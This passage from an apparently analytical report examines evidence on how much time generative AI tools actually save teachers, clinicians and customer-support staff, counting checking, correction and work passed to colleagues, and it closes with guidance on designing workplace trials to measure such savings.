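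Some of the remaining difference may also be real. Gallup's weekly users had chosen to use AI, so their work probably suited it, and they had newer models than the teachers in the 2024 trial. The Aila result is lower still partly because its participants used the tool for few lessons and were compared with colleagues who could use other AI.

Overestimation probably explains some of the rest. Primary teachers in England without Aila spent less than three and a half hours a week on all preparation. American teachers may spend longer, but a typical weekly user could save 3.6 hours on materials only if she would otherwise spend considerably more than that on them.

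One reason teachers overestimate the time AI saves is that they use it to make things they would never have made by hand. In a hypothetical case, a teacher asks AI for a worksheet at three reading levels and has all three versions in ten minutes. Writing them by hand would have taken 90 minutes, so she tells a pollster that she saved 80. But without AI she would have written one version in 30 minutes and given it to everybody. Her working day is only 20 minutes shorter, though her pupils may have better worksheets.

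Poet and Aston saw something similar in the ChatGPT trial, where some teachers used the tool to tailor materials and spent about as long on planning as before. A diary correctly shows no time saved for these teachers, but it does not measure the improvement they were aiming for.

The diaries are also self-reports, and a teacher may not remember on Friday how long she spent planning on Monday, but these errors should affect both groups about equally.

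### From planning time to the working week

Teachers in the ChatGPT trial told NFER that they typically used the time they saved for other planning and teaching tasks or to reduce their overall workload. The trial didn't measure total working hours, so it can't show how common each choice was.

A British poll suggests that many teachers feel AI has lightened their workload without reducing their working hours. The British Educational Training and Technology Show (BETT), a trade show for companies that sell technology to schools, commissioned YouGov to survey 1,033 teachers in June 2026. *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026) reports that half of the teachers said AI had reduced their workload, while a third said it had reduced their working hours. One in ten said AI had increased their workload.

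That means at least one teacher in six felt their workload was lighter even though their working week was no shorter. They may have replaced tedious work with more interesting work, or worked the same hours at a less frantic pace. Some may have had the time filled with other duties, in which case they gained little. The poll results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

The headline on Kenney's article overstates the case in the other direction, since a third of teachers reporting shorter hours is a large share. But these are users' own estimates of AI's effect, and the Danish records described earlier, which covered teachers among other occupations, showed no average change in hours. BETT, the sponsor, had no obvious interest in making the effect on hours look small, because its exhibitors would benefit from good news about AI. Tes' *Teachers’ use of AI soars* (2026), published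 on the same day, also reports little effect on working hours and a rapid decline in teachers' enthusiasm for AI.

Teacher burnout has not fallen as AI has spread. In surveys by RAND, a research institute, 54% of teachers reported burnout in 2021 and 57% in 2026, according to K-12 Dive, an American education news site. Nearly one in five planned to leave their current job.

These figures are a poor guide to AI's effects, because most teachers rarely use it. RAND researcher Sy Doan told K-12 Dive that a majority probably still use it once a month or less. If AI reduced burnout by a substantial six percentage points among the third of teachers who use it weekly, the national rate would fall by only two points, which a change in pay, pupils' behaviour or staffing could easily hide.

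Individual teachers can benefit much more than average. Linda Noble, a 66-year-old social studies teacher in New York, told K-12 Dive that AI saved her seven to eight hours a week and made the job less taxing. When she first heard about AI, she had hoped it might keep her from retiring early. Researchers told the site that most teachers probably save less time. Robin Lake, who directs the Center on Reinventing Public Education, said it was still unknown how much time AI was saving teachers and whether it reduced their burnout.

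### Confidence and wellbeing

Saving time may not be the main way AI affects teachers' wellbeing. In *We Studied How AI Shapes Teachers’ Well-Being. Here’s What We Found*, Marshall and Pressley (2026) surveyed more than 400 American teachers about their confidence in using AI for teaching, workload, anxiety and mental wellbeing. They found no direct link between AI and a lower workload.

Marshall and Pressley found an indirect link between teachers' confidence with AI and their wellbeing. Teachers who were more confident with AI were also more confident that they could engage their pupils. Those who felt able to engage pupils reported a lower workload, which was associated with less anxiety and, in turn, better wellbeing. Marshall and Pressley conclude that AI may help by making teachers feel more capable, even if the amount of work stays the same.

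The study used a structural model, which estimates several such links at once. But researchers choose the order of the links, and data from a single survey can't confirm that the order is right. Teachers with easy classes may feel less anxious, find the workload manageable and have the energy to experiment with AI, which would produce the same correlations even if AI had done nothing for them.

General optimism is another possible explanation, because a cheerful person may answer every question favourably. This explanation is somewhat less likely because workload was clearly linked to teachers' confidence in engaging pupils but not to their confidence in their instructional methods. Optimism alone would probably have produced both links.

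Marshall and Pressley acknowledge that their data come from teachers' own reports at one point in time, and they don't claim that AI improves mental health. Their central measure was confidence in using AI rather than access to it, so the study provides no evidence that giving teachers a licence would by itself make them feel better.

### What happened to pupils

Teachers can save time by working more efficiently or by putting less into the lesson, and a time diary doesn't show which. In the English trials, experts judged the materials to try to tell the two apart, while researchers in a Turkish trial studied the pupils.

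For *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly assigned teachers at a chain of private schools to receive an AI teaching assistant or carry on as usual. The trial covered 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils over ten weeks in spring 2025 (Barshay, 2026, *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*). The tool ran on GPT-4o and followed the Turkish national curriculum (Kirschner, *Efficient ≠ Good*). Teachers used it mainly to produce lecture notes, exercises and exams.

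Pupils whose teachers had the tool rated their courses as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their intrinsic motivation, meaning their wish to learn for its own sake, was 0.11 standard deviations lower. This is a small effect, roughly enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 46th. The effect was larger when the teacher had used AI heavily before the trial.

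The tool did not change pupils' average academic results, but results and confidence fell among the pupils of lower-performing teachers. The researchers used standardised exams marked outside the school, so stricter marking by these teachers can't explain the fall in results. However, the researchers identified lower-performing teachers by their pupils' earlier marks, which also depend on the pupils, so a good teacher with a struggling class could have ended up in this group.

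As in the Aila trial, teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools. The result shows only that giving teachers this assistant led to slightly worse lessons than letting them choose their own tools, not that lessons made without AI are better.

The researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the AI-made materials, so they can't say why motivation fell. Sungu told Barshay that teachers may lose their personal voice when they use AI-generated text, and that stronger teachers may treat it as a first draft while weaker ones use it unchanged. Both ideas are plausible but untested. The tool might also have produced duller exercises than teachers already had.

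The teachers also did not reliably notice a problem. On average, their beliefs about whether AI helps or harms learning did not change during the trial. Those who had used AI more beforehand became more pessimistic and those who had used it less became more optimistic, so a school that relied on its newest users' opinions would have heard mostly favorable ones.

These findings may be compatible with the English trials, in which expert judges found the AI group's materials no worse. A panel reading a worksheet can check that it is accurate and suitable for the age group, but can't see whether a class finds it boring. A teacher's own examples, such as last week's school trip or a pupil's odd question, might improve the lesson a good deal while adding little to the worksheet's quality on paper. The Turkish tool may also have been worse, or the English teachers may have edited more. Many teachers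 in the Aila trial adapted its output before using it.

The combination of time savings and worse results is most worrying for less experienced teachers. In England, new teachers and those unsure of their subject saved the most time. In Turkey, the harm to results was concentrated among pupils of lower-performing teachers. These groups probably overlap, though a new or unsure teacher may still be very good. Poet and Aston point out that teachers with weaker subject knowledge may also find it harder to check AI output for mistakes.

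Judging an AI planning tool only by the time it saves can favour teachers who check its output least. For example, two new teachers might each normally take 40 minutes to plan a lesson on electricity. With AI, one gets a draft in five minutes, spends 25 minutes correcting and adapting it, and saves ten minutes. The other uses the draft unchanged and saves 35, but her pupils may have learned less, and she has missed a chance to learn how to plan the lesson. The Education Endowment Foundation raises the same concern about professional expertise if teachers hand the whole task to AI, though neither English trial ran long enough to test it.

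Sungu and colleagues call this a principal-agent problem, the economist's term for when one party relies on another whose effort it can't fully see. The school wants good lessons and the teacher prepares them, but the school sees only that the worksheets are ready. It would be unfair to blame teachers for taking the shortcut if the school had bought the tool to save time and measured only the time saved.

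If AI-made materials make a class harder to engage, the extra effort of teaching it could offset some of the time teachers save on planning. Marshall and Pressley found that teachers who felt less able to engage pupils reported a heavier workload. None of the three trials can show how often AI-made materials have this effect, because the English ones didn't measure pupils' motivation or learning, and the Turkish trial's main findings cover pupils and teachers' beliefs but not teachers' working hours.

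## Work added elsewhere, and who keeps the time saved

Harder lessons are only one kind of work that an AI tool can add. The earlier sum for marking essays counted added work only when it fell on the teacher herself. The saving for her whole workplace also depends on her colleagues' time:

net time = time by hand − checking − correction − new tasks − work passed to colleagues

Checking means reading the tool's output for errors, and correction means fixing them. New tasks are those that exist only because of the tool, such as asking patients for permission to record them. Work added elsewhere is anything a colleague has to do because of the tool. It takes none of the user's own time, so she can save time while her workplace as a whole loses it.

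### A worked example

*Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* describes a small test in which orthopaedic doctors took an average of 81.2 seconds to write up a new patient and 55.1 seconds to edit a note drafted by generative AI. The researchers calculated that this would save about 17 minutes in a clinic with 40 new patients. The table starts from their figures and adds guesses for the terms they didn't measure.

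| Term | Minutes per clinic day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 40 notes by hand | 54.1 | Measured, 81.2 seconds each |
| Checking and correcting 40 drafts | −36.7 | Measured together, 55.1 seconds each |
| New tasks: starting the software and pasting in the note | −6.7 | Assumed, 10 seconds each |
| Work passed to colleagues: queries about four notes | −8.0 | Assumed, 2 minutes each |
| Net | 2.7 | |

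The doctor gains nearly 11 minutes a day, but the clinic gains less than three. Editing took a third less time than writing, but the net result depends heavily on guesses, such as how long it takes to start the software and paste in the note. If that took 20 seconds, the doctor would gain only four minutes and the clinic would lose four.

The ten-second figure may be too low. *For the record*, a 2026 review of scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, cites a comparison of products in which signing in and starting a recording took four to seven steps. With most of them, clinicians also had to copy the note into the patient's record.

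### Checking and correcting notes

According to the same review, researchers seldom measure how much editing AI-drafted notes need. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. That is almost five times the 55 seconds the orthopaedic doctors took, and about as long as doctors in the UCLA trial spent on a whole note before they had a scribe. Longer or more complicated visits could explain part of the difference, but a buyer can't assume that 55 seconds is typical.

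Clinicians can't safely skip checking the notes. The review reports that human checking cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Current AI scribes may make fewer mistakes, but they still make some that matter. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians corrected drug names, doses and the side of the body affected. Some drafts also recorded an emergency department visit as a hospital stay.

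Clinicians also edit drafts that contain no outright mistakes. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, a specialist complained that the software could make a medicine prescribed for an overactive bladder look like the wrong treatment for an infection. Other clinicians noted which symptoms the patient did not have, which helps to rule out a diagnosis, or added details needed for billing and legal reasons.

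Counting all of this editing time as correction would exaggerate how much work the software's mistakes create. A doctor who changes "left knee" to "right knee" is fixing an error in the draft, but one who adds a detail about a patient's headaches would have had to type it anyway.

Longer notes can also add work for the people who read them. In *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians*, time in notes fell from 6.2 to 5.3 minutes per appointment among 92 clinicians, while progress notes became about 5% longer. At that rate, a note that took a colleague three minutes to read would take about nine seconds more. The extra time is trivial for one reader but could add up when many people treat the same patient.

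### When work moves to the evening

Time savings during the day can also come with more work after hours. Haberle, Cleveland and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of nuance DAX ambient listening AI documentation*, compared 99 clinicians who used an early version of DAX between March and September 2022 with 76 matched clinicians who did not. The median use rate was 47%. Lobentanzer reports that documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.54 minutes per patient, a saving of about 46 seconds, or 12 minutes for a doctor who sees 16 patients. But DAX users' time in the record system after hours rose significantly.

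The documentation figure may already include notes that clinicians wrote in the evening, so simply subtracting the second result from the first would be a mistake. Clinicians may have spent less time on documentation in total while doing more record-keeping at home. Even so, their work engagement scores tended to improve, while non-participants' scores got worse.

The increase in evening work may have been specific to that version of the product, which sent each draft to a human reviewer before the clinician saw it. *Enhancing clinical documentation with ambient artificial intelligence* suggests that the delay led clinicians to finish notes after hours. Abridge, the scribe tested in that study, took a median of 76 seconds to produce a draft in July 2023 and 38 seconds by April 2024, so some clinicians could finish a note before the next patient came in.

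Later results fit this explanation. The 92 clinicians whose notes grew longer did almost the same amount of off-hours work before and after they got a scribe. In the randomised trial at Providence, which tested a later version of DAX, clinicians spent an average of 2.5 fewer hours a week on after-hours documentation, according to TechTarget's *Providence Health's ACI test shows burnout improvements*. The 2022 study is therefore a poor guide to how current scribes affect after-hours work, though it does show that time per note can fall while after-hours work increases.

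### Replies to patients' messages

Checking has cancelled out more of the benefit of another product, which drafts replies to patients' messages on a health system's website. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts, published between 2023 and 2025. In pilots with real patients, clinicians rarely used the drafts and nearly always edited them before sending. Many felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

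Two early American pilots of AI-drafted replies, both published in 2024, found no time savings. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reports that 122 doctors at UC San Diego Health spent longer reading messages once they had drafts, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. The doctors still valued the drafts as a compassionate starting point. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* reports that reading and writing times at Stanford did not change, but scores for task load and emotional exhaustion improved.

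*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a later study at a Dutch hospital, found that clinicians used the draft as a template for 58% of messages and wrote faster when they kept a good part of it. But they took longer to read before acting, presumably because they had two texts to read, so their total time in the inbox stayed about the same.

Drafts that nobody needs can take up time too. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* covers 75 health professionals in New York between October 2023 and August 2024. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered. Overall, staff used 19.4% of the drafts. According to TechTarget, the researchers estimated that reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time spent on a message. This figure is rough because they weren't certain whether staff had read the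 drafts they didn't use. Patients did get replies about 7% sooner.

Faster replies, like notes finished sooner, don't necessarily mean less work. A much larger study at Columbia University Irving Medical Center measured how long 1,542 clinicians took to send 983,154 replies. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) reports that response time rose by 8.6% after the hospital introduced Epic's drafts in December 2024, but was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft. Clinicians may have used the drafts mainly for messages that were easy to answer, which would make the second figure too favourable. The hospital did not assign the drafts at random, so the 8.6% rise could have another cause.

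The share of replies sent after hours did not change significantly overall. Using a draft was associated with a 3.67-point fall in that share for queries about test results that arrived during the day, but a 4.52-point rise for messages that arrived outside working hours. Yesil thinks ready-made drafts make it easier for doctors to answer from home. Some may be glad to have fewer messages waiting the next morning, while others may feel they can no longer leave a message until then. The after-hours results changed with the definition of working hours.

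The time doctors spend editing AI-drafted messages also depends on the type of message. A 2026 study by Poursoltan and colleagues examined these edits. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) reports that messages interpreting clinical information took the most time each, while scheduling messages took the most in total because doctors edited them so often. For example, if a doctor spends three minutes correcting each of five explanations of test results and 30 seconds correcting each of 40 messages about appointments, the appointment messages take 20 minutes in total and the test results take 15.

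Scheduling drafts may be easier to improve than explanations of test results, because the software could look up free appointments, whereas explaining a result requires judgement. A developer who looked only at the hardest messages would work on the explanations first. A hospital could also have reception staff correct the scheduling drafts, but that would pass the work to colleagues rather than remove it.

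Longer drafts are more likely to need heavy editing. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the researcher Burdick says doctors he works with save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He thinks a doctor who has to change three-quarters of a draft might be better off starting again. These are doctors' impressions and a researcher's judgement, not timings. Burdick's team also analysed 146,000 portal conversations, and Patient Care Online (2026) reports that the TADPOLE method reduced the editing needed by 26%. Less editing should save time, but the doctor still has to read the whole draft.

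### Work passed to other people

Some products save time for one group of workers by giving work to another. At Massachusetts General Hospital, 181 primary care clinicians joined a programme in which software recorded each visit and generated text. A remote human scribe then entered the final note by hand for the clinician to review, according to Mass General Brigham's *Hybrid ambient documentation reduces after hours work*. Clinicians' after-hours work fell by 41%, and the share of notes still unfinished after two days fell by 66%.

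This is a large benefit for the clinicians, but software alone did not produce it, and any calculation of the net time saved should include the scribes' hours. The hospital may still have chosen sensibly, since scribes cost less per hour than doctors and documentation is their job.

In other cases nobody plans for the extra work, which Fox and colleagues call "patchwork". *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) describes patchwork as the extra human labour that makes up for the gap between what an AI system is supposed to do and what it does. Examples include care workers who had to operate and maintain care robots, and caseworkers who repaired administrative processes that algorithms had disrupted. An evaluation can easily miss such work because it often falls to people who are not the tool's official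 users, and they may not record it as a separate task.

Chatbots can create work for people who never use them. In the first version of their Danish study, published in 2025, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had created new tasks for about 8% of workers, including some non-users. Teachers, for example, now had to work out whether pupils had used ChatGPT for their homework. A trial that gave half the teachers in a school a planning tool would not detect this extra work, because pupils' use of chatbots affects both groups.

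Workers can also pass poor AI output to one another. In 2025, BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American employees about "workslop", their term for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful. About 40% said they had received some in the past month, and estimated that each case took nearly two hours to deal with.

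These figures are probably better evidence that the problem is common than of how much time it wastes. Recipients often had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, and people received careless work before chatbots existed. BetterUp has a commercial interest in workplace problems that coaching might solve. The survey also covered employees in general, so we can't tell from it how often nurses get useless AI-written handovers or teachers get useless AI-written lesson plans.

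### Answering for the system's decisions

Workers who have to answer for an AI system's decisions can take on extra work that a time study of the task would not record. For *From Tool to Agent* (2026), Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 American workers about AI systems they used regularly. Six were doctors, five worked in banks, and five worked in jobs where a system scheduled staff, allocated resources or made recommendations that people were expected to follow. The researchers looked for what they call "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which a worker remains responsible for an outcome even though the system now makes the decision.

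The researchers found this added work most clearly in the banks, where software approved or refused loans and staff had to tell the customers. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. Staff often couldn't see the reason for a refusal, so they couldn't advise the customer on what to change. One loan officer could only apologise when two friends in very similar situations got opposite decisions. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed natural disasters or problems with medical insurance, circumstances the software gave them little scope to consider.

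The banks' software processed applications much faster than staff used to, so a study that timed only the decision would have found a large saving but missed the harder conversations with customers afterwards.

In the five jobs that a system directed, workers had to explain why they departed from its output, but not why they followed it. A recruiting director said that anyone who disagreed with a recommendation had to justify it to the team. A crew member at a chain wondered why the system kept giving the same colleague the same station, but had no way to find out. Staff also missed talking to managers and co-workers, from whom they used to learn the job.

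The doctors, by contrast, used software that flagged possible problems on scans or suggested diagnoses. They mainly wanted it to warn them when it might be unreliable, for example because a scan was of poor quality. Because the doctors made the final decisions themselves, the interviews don't show that clinicians are held responsible for decisions they did not make. The healthcare group also included no nurses or aides, and nobody in the study was a teacher or social worker.

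Some of those workers, such as a benefits caseworker who must tell a family that software has rejected their claim, probably face much the same problem as the bank staff. The call screeners in Allegheny County, who have an override procedure, resemble the recruiting director.

A doctor who uses an AI scribe has full authority to change the note and is legally responsible for it, but that authority is much less useful if she has no time to read the draft. If a hospital books more patients because it expects the scribe to save time, she could lose the time she needs to check the draft.

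### Who gets a real saving

When a tool still saves time after these deductions, an employer can leave the time with the worker, fill it with other duties, use it to treat more patients, or share its value through higher pay.

The Danish records, which showed no average change in earnings or hours, are still the best evidence on this question. In the 2025 version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that AI saved users about 3% of their working time and that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain went into their pay. If AI made a worker earning $50,000 a year 3% more productive, and 5% of that gain went into her pay, she would earn about $75 more a year.

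Pay in schools and public hospitals may respond even less. A teacher on a fixed pay scale earns the same however quickly she marks, so her gain has to come as free time or better work. Teachers in England and America have reported more gain in the quality of their work than in free time.

In American healthcare, some of the saved time seems to go into seeing more patients. The five-site study of scribes found about half an extra visit per clinician a week. Mass General Brigham reports that billed work in the Massachusetts General programme rose by 12% while after-hours work fell. Clinicians and their employers can both gain in this way, though some of the 12% may reflect fuller notes that support higher bills rather than more care.

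Vendors present seeing more patients as a benefit. Healthcare IT News' *Ambient AI doesn't improve efficiency across the board, study finds* reports Microsoft's claim that clinicians at Northwestern Medicine could see more patients with DAX Copilot. But the same article covers a study at Atrium Health in North Carolina, which found no significant improvement in the organisation's key metrics after DAX was introduced. A hospital that budgets for extra visits may therefore not get them, and its managers might then press staff to see more patients.

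None of these studies shows an employer ordering clinicians to see more patients because they had a scribe. Some clinicians may have chosen to fit in another visit, and many American health systems pay doctors partly by the amount they bill, so those doctors can earn more from extra visits. The nurses and assistants who prepare the extra patients usually can't, though their work increases even if they have no scribe themselves.

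An employer can also decide in advance to let staff keep the time saved. "We didn't roll this out as a productivity thing," a Providence executive told TechTarget, saying the aim was to reduce burnout. After-hours work there fell, which is consistent with that policy, but no study has tested whether clinicians keep more of the time saved when their employer sets no target for extra visits.

### Customer support

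The strongest evidence that AI can produce a large net gain comes from outside hospitals and schools. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant, built on the 2020 language model GPT-3, suggested replies that agents could use or ignore during text chats with customers. Lobentanzer reports that productivity rose by 15% on average, so an agent who used to resolve 20 problems in a shift would resolve 23.

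The researchers counted problems resolved per hour, which is a better measure than the time taken to write a reply. Time spent checking and correcting suggestions would lower that count, so the 15% gain already accounts for it. The measure could still miss work passed to other departments.

Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most from the tool, which passes on what good workers know. The most experienced agents, who already had that knowledge, improved much less, and the quality of their work sometimes fell. Agents also gained more on relatively rare problems, with which they had less practice. Similarly, in the English trials, teachers who were less sure of their subject saved more planning time.

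The agents' working lives seem to have improved as well. Customers were more polite to agents who had the assistant and asked for a manager less often. Fewer agents left, and the drop was largest among newer agents. The turnover result is less certain than the productivity result. The researchers could measure the same agent's output before and after the assistant arrived, but for turnover they had to compare agents who had the assistant with agents who did not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

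Customer support suits AI unusually well because the same problems recur, the whole conversation is in text, and the company can quickly see whether a problem has been resolved. A hospital's appointment desk does similar work, but nursing and teaching have far less in common with it. The 15% increase in problems resolved per hour also doesn't measure who kept the gain. The employer benefits directly, while the agents benefit only if the work becomes easier, their pay rises or they get some of the time back.

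## How to test whether an AI system improves work

An employer can avoid many of the measurement problems described so far, but only by planning the test before staff get the tool. Afterwards, nobody can measure how long the work used to take, and the most enthusiastic staff have already changed how they do it. A hypothetical hospital has 200 ward nurses, who each write four handover notes a shift to brief the next shift on each patient. Each note takes eight minutes, and the hospital is considering buying a program to draft them.

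### State the benefit in advance

If a vendor promises only that a program will save time, almost any result will seem to confirm the promise. Lobentanzer's review of expected and realised gains therefore recommends stating every expected benefit as a number and later measuring the result in the same units. Lobentanzer also advises planners to subtract the time staff spend overseeing the tool, to say which workers and tasks should benefit, and to record what both users and developers expect. Forecasts from outside experts cannot replace this record. In METR's first trial, economists predicted that AI would cut programmers' time by 39% and machine-learning experts predicted 38%, both further from the measured result than the programmers' own forecast of 24%.

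*The Agentic Automation Canvas* (Lobentanzer, 2026) provides a template in which planners record each expected benefit's current value, expected value, monthly volume of work, the group of staff it applies to and their assumptions. Users and developers each rate their confidence in the benefit as low, medium or high, which should show before the contract is signed whether only one side believes in it.

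The template also subtracts checking. If the program cuts writing time from eight minutes to three, but reading the draft takes two, the expected saving is

4 notes × (8 − 3 − 2) = 12 minutes a shift

Without the checking time, the saving would have been 20 minutes. The template lists poor uptake as a risk but doesn't include it in this calculation, so the hospital has to multiply the saving by the use rate itself. If nurses use the program for a third of their notes, the saving falls from 12 minutes to four.

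Before buying the program, the hospital should also write down the smallest time saving that would justify renewing the contract, because four minutes a shift will look more impressive to managers who have already bought it. Lobentanzer is using the template on several projects but has not yet shown that it makes forecasts more accurate. The template also counts only gains as benefits and records possible harms separately, so the hospital would have to add outcomes that might get worse, such as unpaid time after the shift.

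### Choose the instruments

The hospital can choose from several instruments, each of which misses something.

| Instrument | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | Time in the software, for every user, at little cost | Work on paper, in conversation or in other software |
| Diary | Work done at home or on paper | Whatever the worker forgets or rounds off |
| Direct observation | What the worker does, including waiting | Evening work and rare events |
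| NASA Task Load Index | How demanding the work feels, in six parts | How long it took |
| Physician Task Load scale | Four of those six parts | Frustration, and how well the worker thinks the task went |
| Burnout questionnaire | Lasting exhaustion and detachment | What caused it, and often small changes |

Researchers who use diaries need a plan for missing entries. In the English ChatGPT trial, Roy and colleagues planned to replace up to two missing weeks in each five-week period with the teacher's own average. They also paid schools £100 per teacher if the school completed all ten weekly diaries.

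The NASA Task Load Index measures mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance. *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Family Physicians* describes two ways to score it. In the original method, people rate each part from 0 to 100, then compare the parts in pairs to show which matter most. Comparing all 15 pairs is a lot of work for a nurse at the end of a shift, so researchers now often take a simple average of the ratings. But an average can hide a change in the kind of strain. If the program lowers mental demand by 30 points and raises frustration by 30, the average stays the same, so the hospital should report each part as well.

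The Physician Task Load scale leaves out frustration and performance because they overlap with burnout. Olson and colleagues shortened the questionnaire further, to three questions about writing notes, and found that the score fell by 2.64 points on a ten-point scale with Abridge. In the UCLA trial, task load fell by 39.9 points on a 400-point scale with DAX, equivalent to about one point on a ten-point scale. The two results can't be compared directly because the questions differed and only the UCLA trial had a control group. A hospital that wants to compare its results with published ones should use an existing questionnaire unchanged.

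The share of workers counted as burnt out depends heavily on the cutoff. Olson and colleagues used a single five-point question and counted anyone who scored three ("I am beginning to burn out") or more. A one-point improvement therefore counts as recovery for a nurse who moves from three to two, but not for one who moves from five to four. In their study, the share with burnout fell by 13 percentage points, but the average score fell only from 4.59 to 4.12 on a ten-point version of the scale. Reporting both figures would show whether a few people improved a lot or many improved slightly around the cutoff.

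Task load is a better main measure of strain than burnout for a ten-week trial, because burnout also depends on staffing, pay and management. *Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability as a Predictor of Task Load* (Melnick, Harry and colleagues, 2020) examines how the usability of record software relates to doctors' task load and burnout. A hospital could measure usability, task load and burnout too, because nurses may find a program easy to use and still feel just as tired.

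### Observation in Singapore

Activity logs can overstate the time a note takes because they may keep counting when a clinician leaves the note open and does something else. For their study at Singapore General Hospital, Tan and Heng therefore had one of five trained observers sit in the consulting room and time everything the clinician did on the computer before, during and just after each consultation. When clinicians used the AI scribe, this included the 10 to 30 seconds they waited for the draft and the time they spent editing it and copying it into the patient's record by hand.

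The same observer watched each clinician in two clinic sessions within two weeks, one with the scribe and one without. Comparing each clinician's two sessions keeps differences between fast and slow writers from affecting the result. Seven of the nine clinicians spent 8% to 35% less time on documentation with the scribe.

Scribes saved an average of 0.8 minutes per consultation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 1.5 minutes. Total time per patient fell by 0.6 minutes, with an interval from a fall of 2.6 minutes to a rise of 1.4. Tan and Heng conclude that hospitals should not expect scribes to let clinics see more patients. That conclusion is too strong, because the interval includes a fall of 2.6 minutes per patient, which would make room for about two more patients in a session of ten.

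The clinicians were also unusual. To take part, they had to have written at least 30 notes with the scribe in the previous three months, and Tan and Heng picked nine of the 27 who qualified, partly because their schedules fitted. The clinicians chose which session to use the scribe in. They also knew somebody was watching, and people often behave differently when observed (the Hawthorne effect). A clinician might look at the patient more when an observer is timing eye contact.

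Being observed also meant that clinicians had to finish their notes during the consultation or straight afterwards, so the study could not detect a shift of work to the evening like the one that happened with the early version of DAX.

*Ambient scribe in general practice* used continuous observation and found a similar result. Documentation took 42.7 seconds less per consultation, but the whole consultation took as long as before. Neither doctors nor patients noticed better communication, however, so the extra eye contact in Singapore may not be typical.

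The Singapore study covered 169 consultations, or about 38 hours of clinical work, and the researchers had to train observers and work around clinic schedules. Observing all 200 nurses would cost far too much. The hospital could instead observe about 20 shifts and compare the results with the activity log to check whether the log is reliable enough to use for the other nurses.

### Choose the comparison

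Timing the nurses before and after they get the program couldn't rule out other causes of a change, such as a quieter ward. The result would also depend on who took part and when the hospital measured. Nurses who volunteer are probably more enthusiastic and better with computers than their colleagues. In the first fortnight, nurses may still be learning the program, which makes it look worse than it is, or be excited about something new, which makes it look better. If the hospital asks nurses whether the program it bought has helped, some will say yes to be polite.

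Roy and colleagues thought ChatGPT might slow teachers down at first, so they took their main result from the second five weeks. To make respondents less likely to give favorable answers out of politeness, the hospital could have an outsider run the survey without naming the product.

Random assignment deals with most of the other problems, but the results still apply mainly to the kind of people who joined the trial. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that schools volunteering for a ChatGPT trial probably already liked the idea. They also warn that teachers told to avoid AI might become demoralised, which would make the tool look better by comparison.

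The hospital then has to decide what to randomise.

| Randomise by | When it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Each worker uses the tool alone | Colleagues may share its output |
| School or ward | Staff plan or write together | Needs more people |
| Date of rollout | Everyone will get the tool eventually | No long-term comparison group |
| Task | Workers can't choose or abandon tasks | Workers may avoid tasks they must do without the tool |

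Person-by-person assignment suits AI scribes, since doctors mostly write their own notes. Science teachers often plan together, so Roy and colleagues randomised whole schools.

Randomising groups costs precision, because people in the same school or ward tend to resemble one another. The number of participants has to rise by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people per group and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between groups. Roy and colleagues had about 3.8 teachers per school and assumed that ρ was 0.02, so they needed only about 6% more teachers. With 20 nurses per ward and a ρ of 0.05, the hospital would need nearly twice as many nurses.

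Staggered rollout is the easiest design to defend to staff, because everyone eventually gets the tool. Afshar and Baumann used this design in Wisconsin. More people have the tool as such a trial goes on, so the analysis must separate the tool's effect from seasonal changes. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) explains how to run and monitor scribe trials within routine care, and UW Health says other health systems can use the playbook for free.

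METR's second trial shows what can go wrong when researchers randomise tasks. Some programmers held tasks back, and some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One finished none of those tasks. Others wrote more documentation or better code in one condition than in the other, so their times with and without AI were not for the same work. METR is considering assigning each programmer to work entirely with or without AI, which it expects would reduce these problems but make more people refuse to join.

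### Allow for low use

Suppose the hospital gives the program to a random half of its nurses, who use it for a third of their notes. The comparison group can't use it at all. Nurses with the program spend one minute less per note on average, counting the notes they wrote by hand. This is the intention-to-treat effect. The saving on the notes written with the program is

effect per use = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (use rate with the tool − use rate without it)

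= 1 minute ÷ (1/3 − 0) = 3 minutes

The formula assumes that having the program doesn't affect the notes a nurse writes without it, which could be wrong. She might start a draft with the program, give up and write the note herself, in which case the program adds time to a note that counts as unassisted. The program might also leave her less tired, so that she writes her unassisted notes faster.

Even if the assumption holds, the three minutes apply only to the notes for which nurses chose the program. If they used it for simple patients, it might save less time, or none, on other patients' notes. The hospital therefore can't predict how much time a compulsory program would save by multiplying three minutes by the total number of notes.

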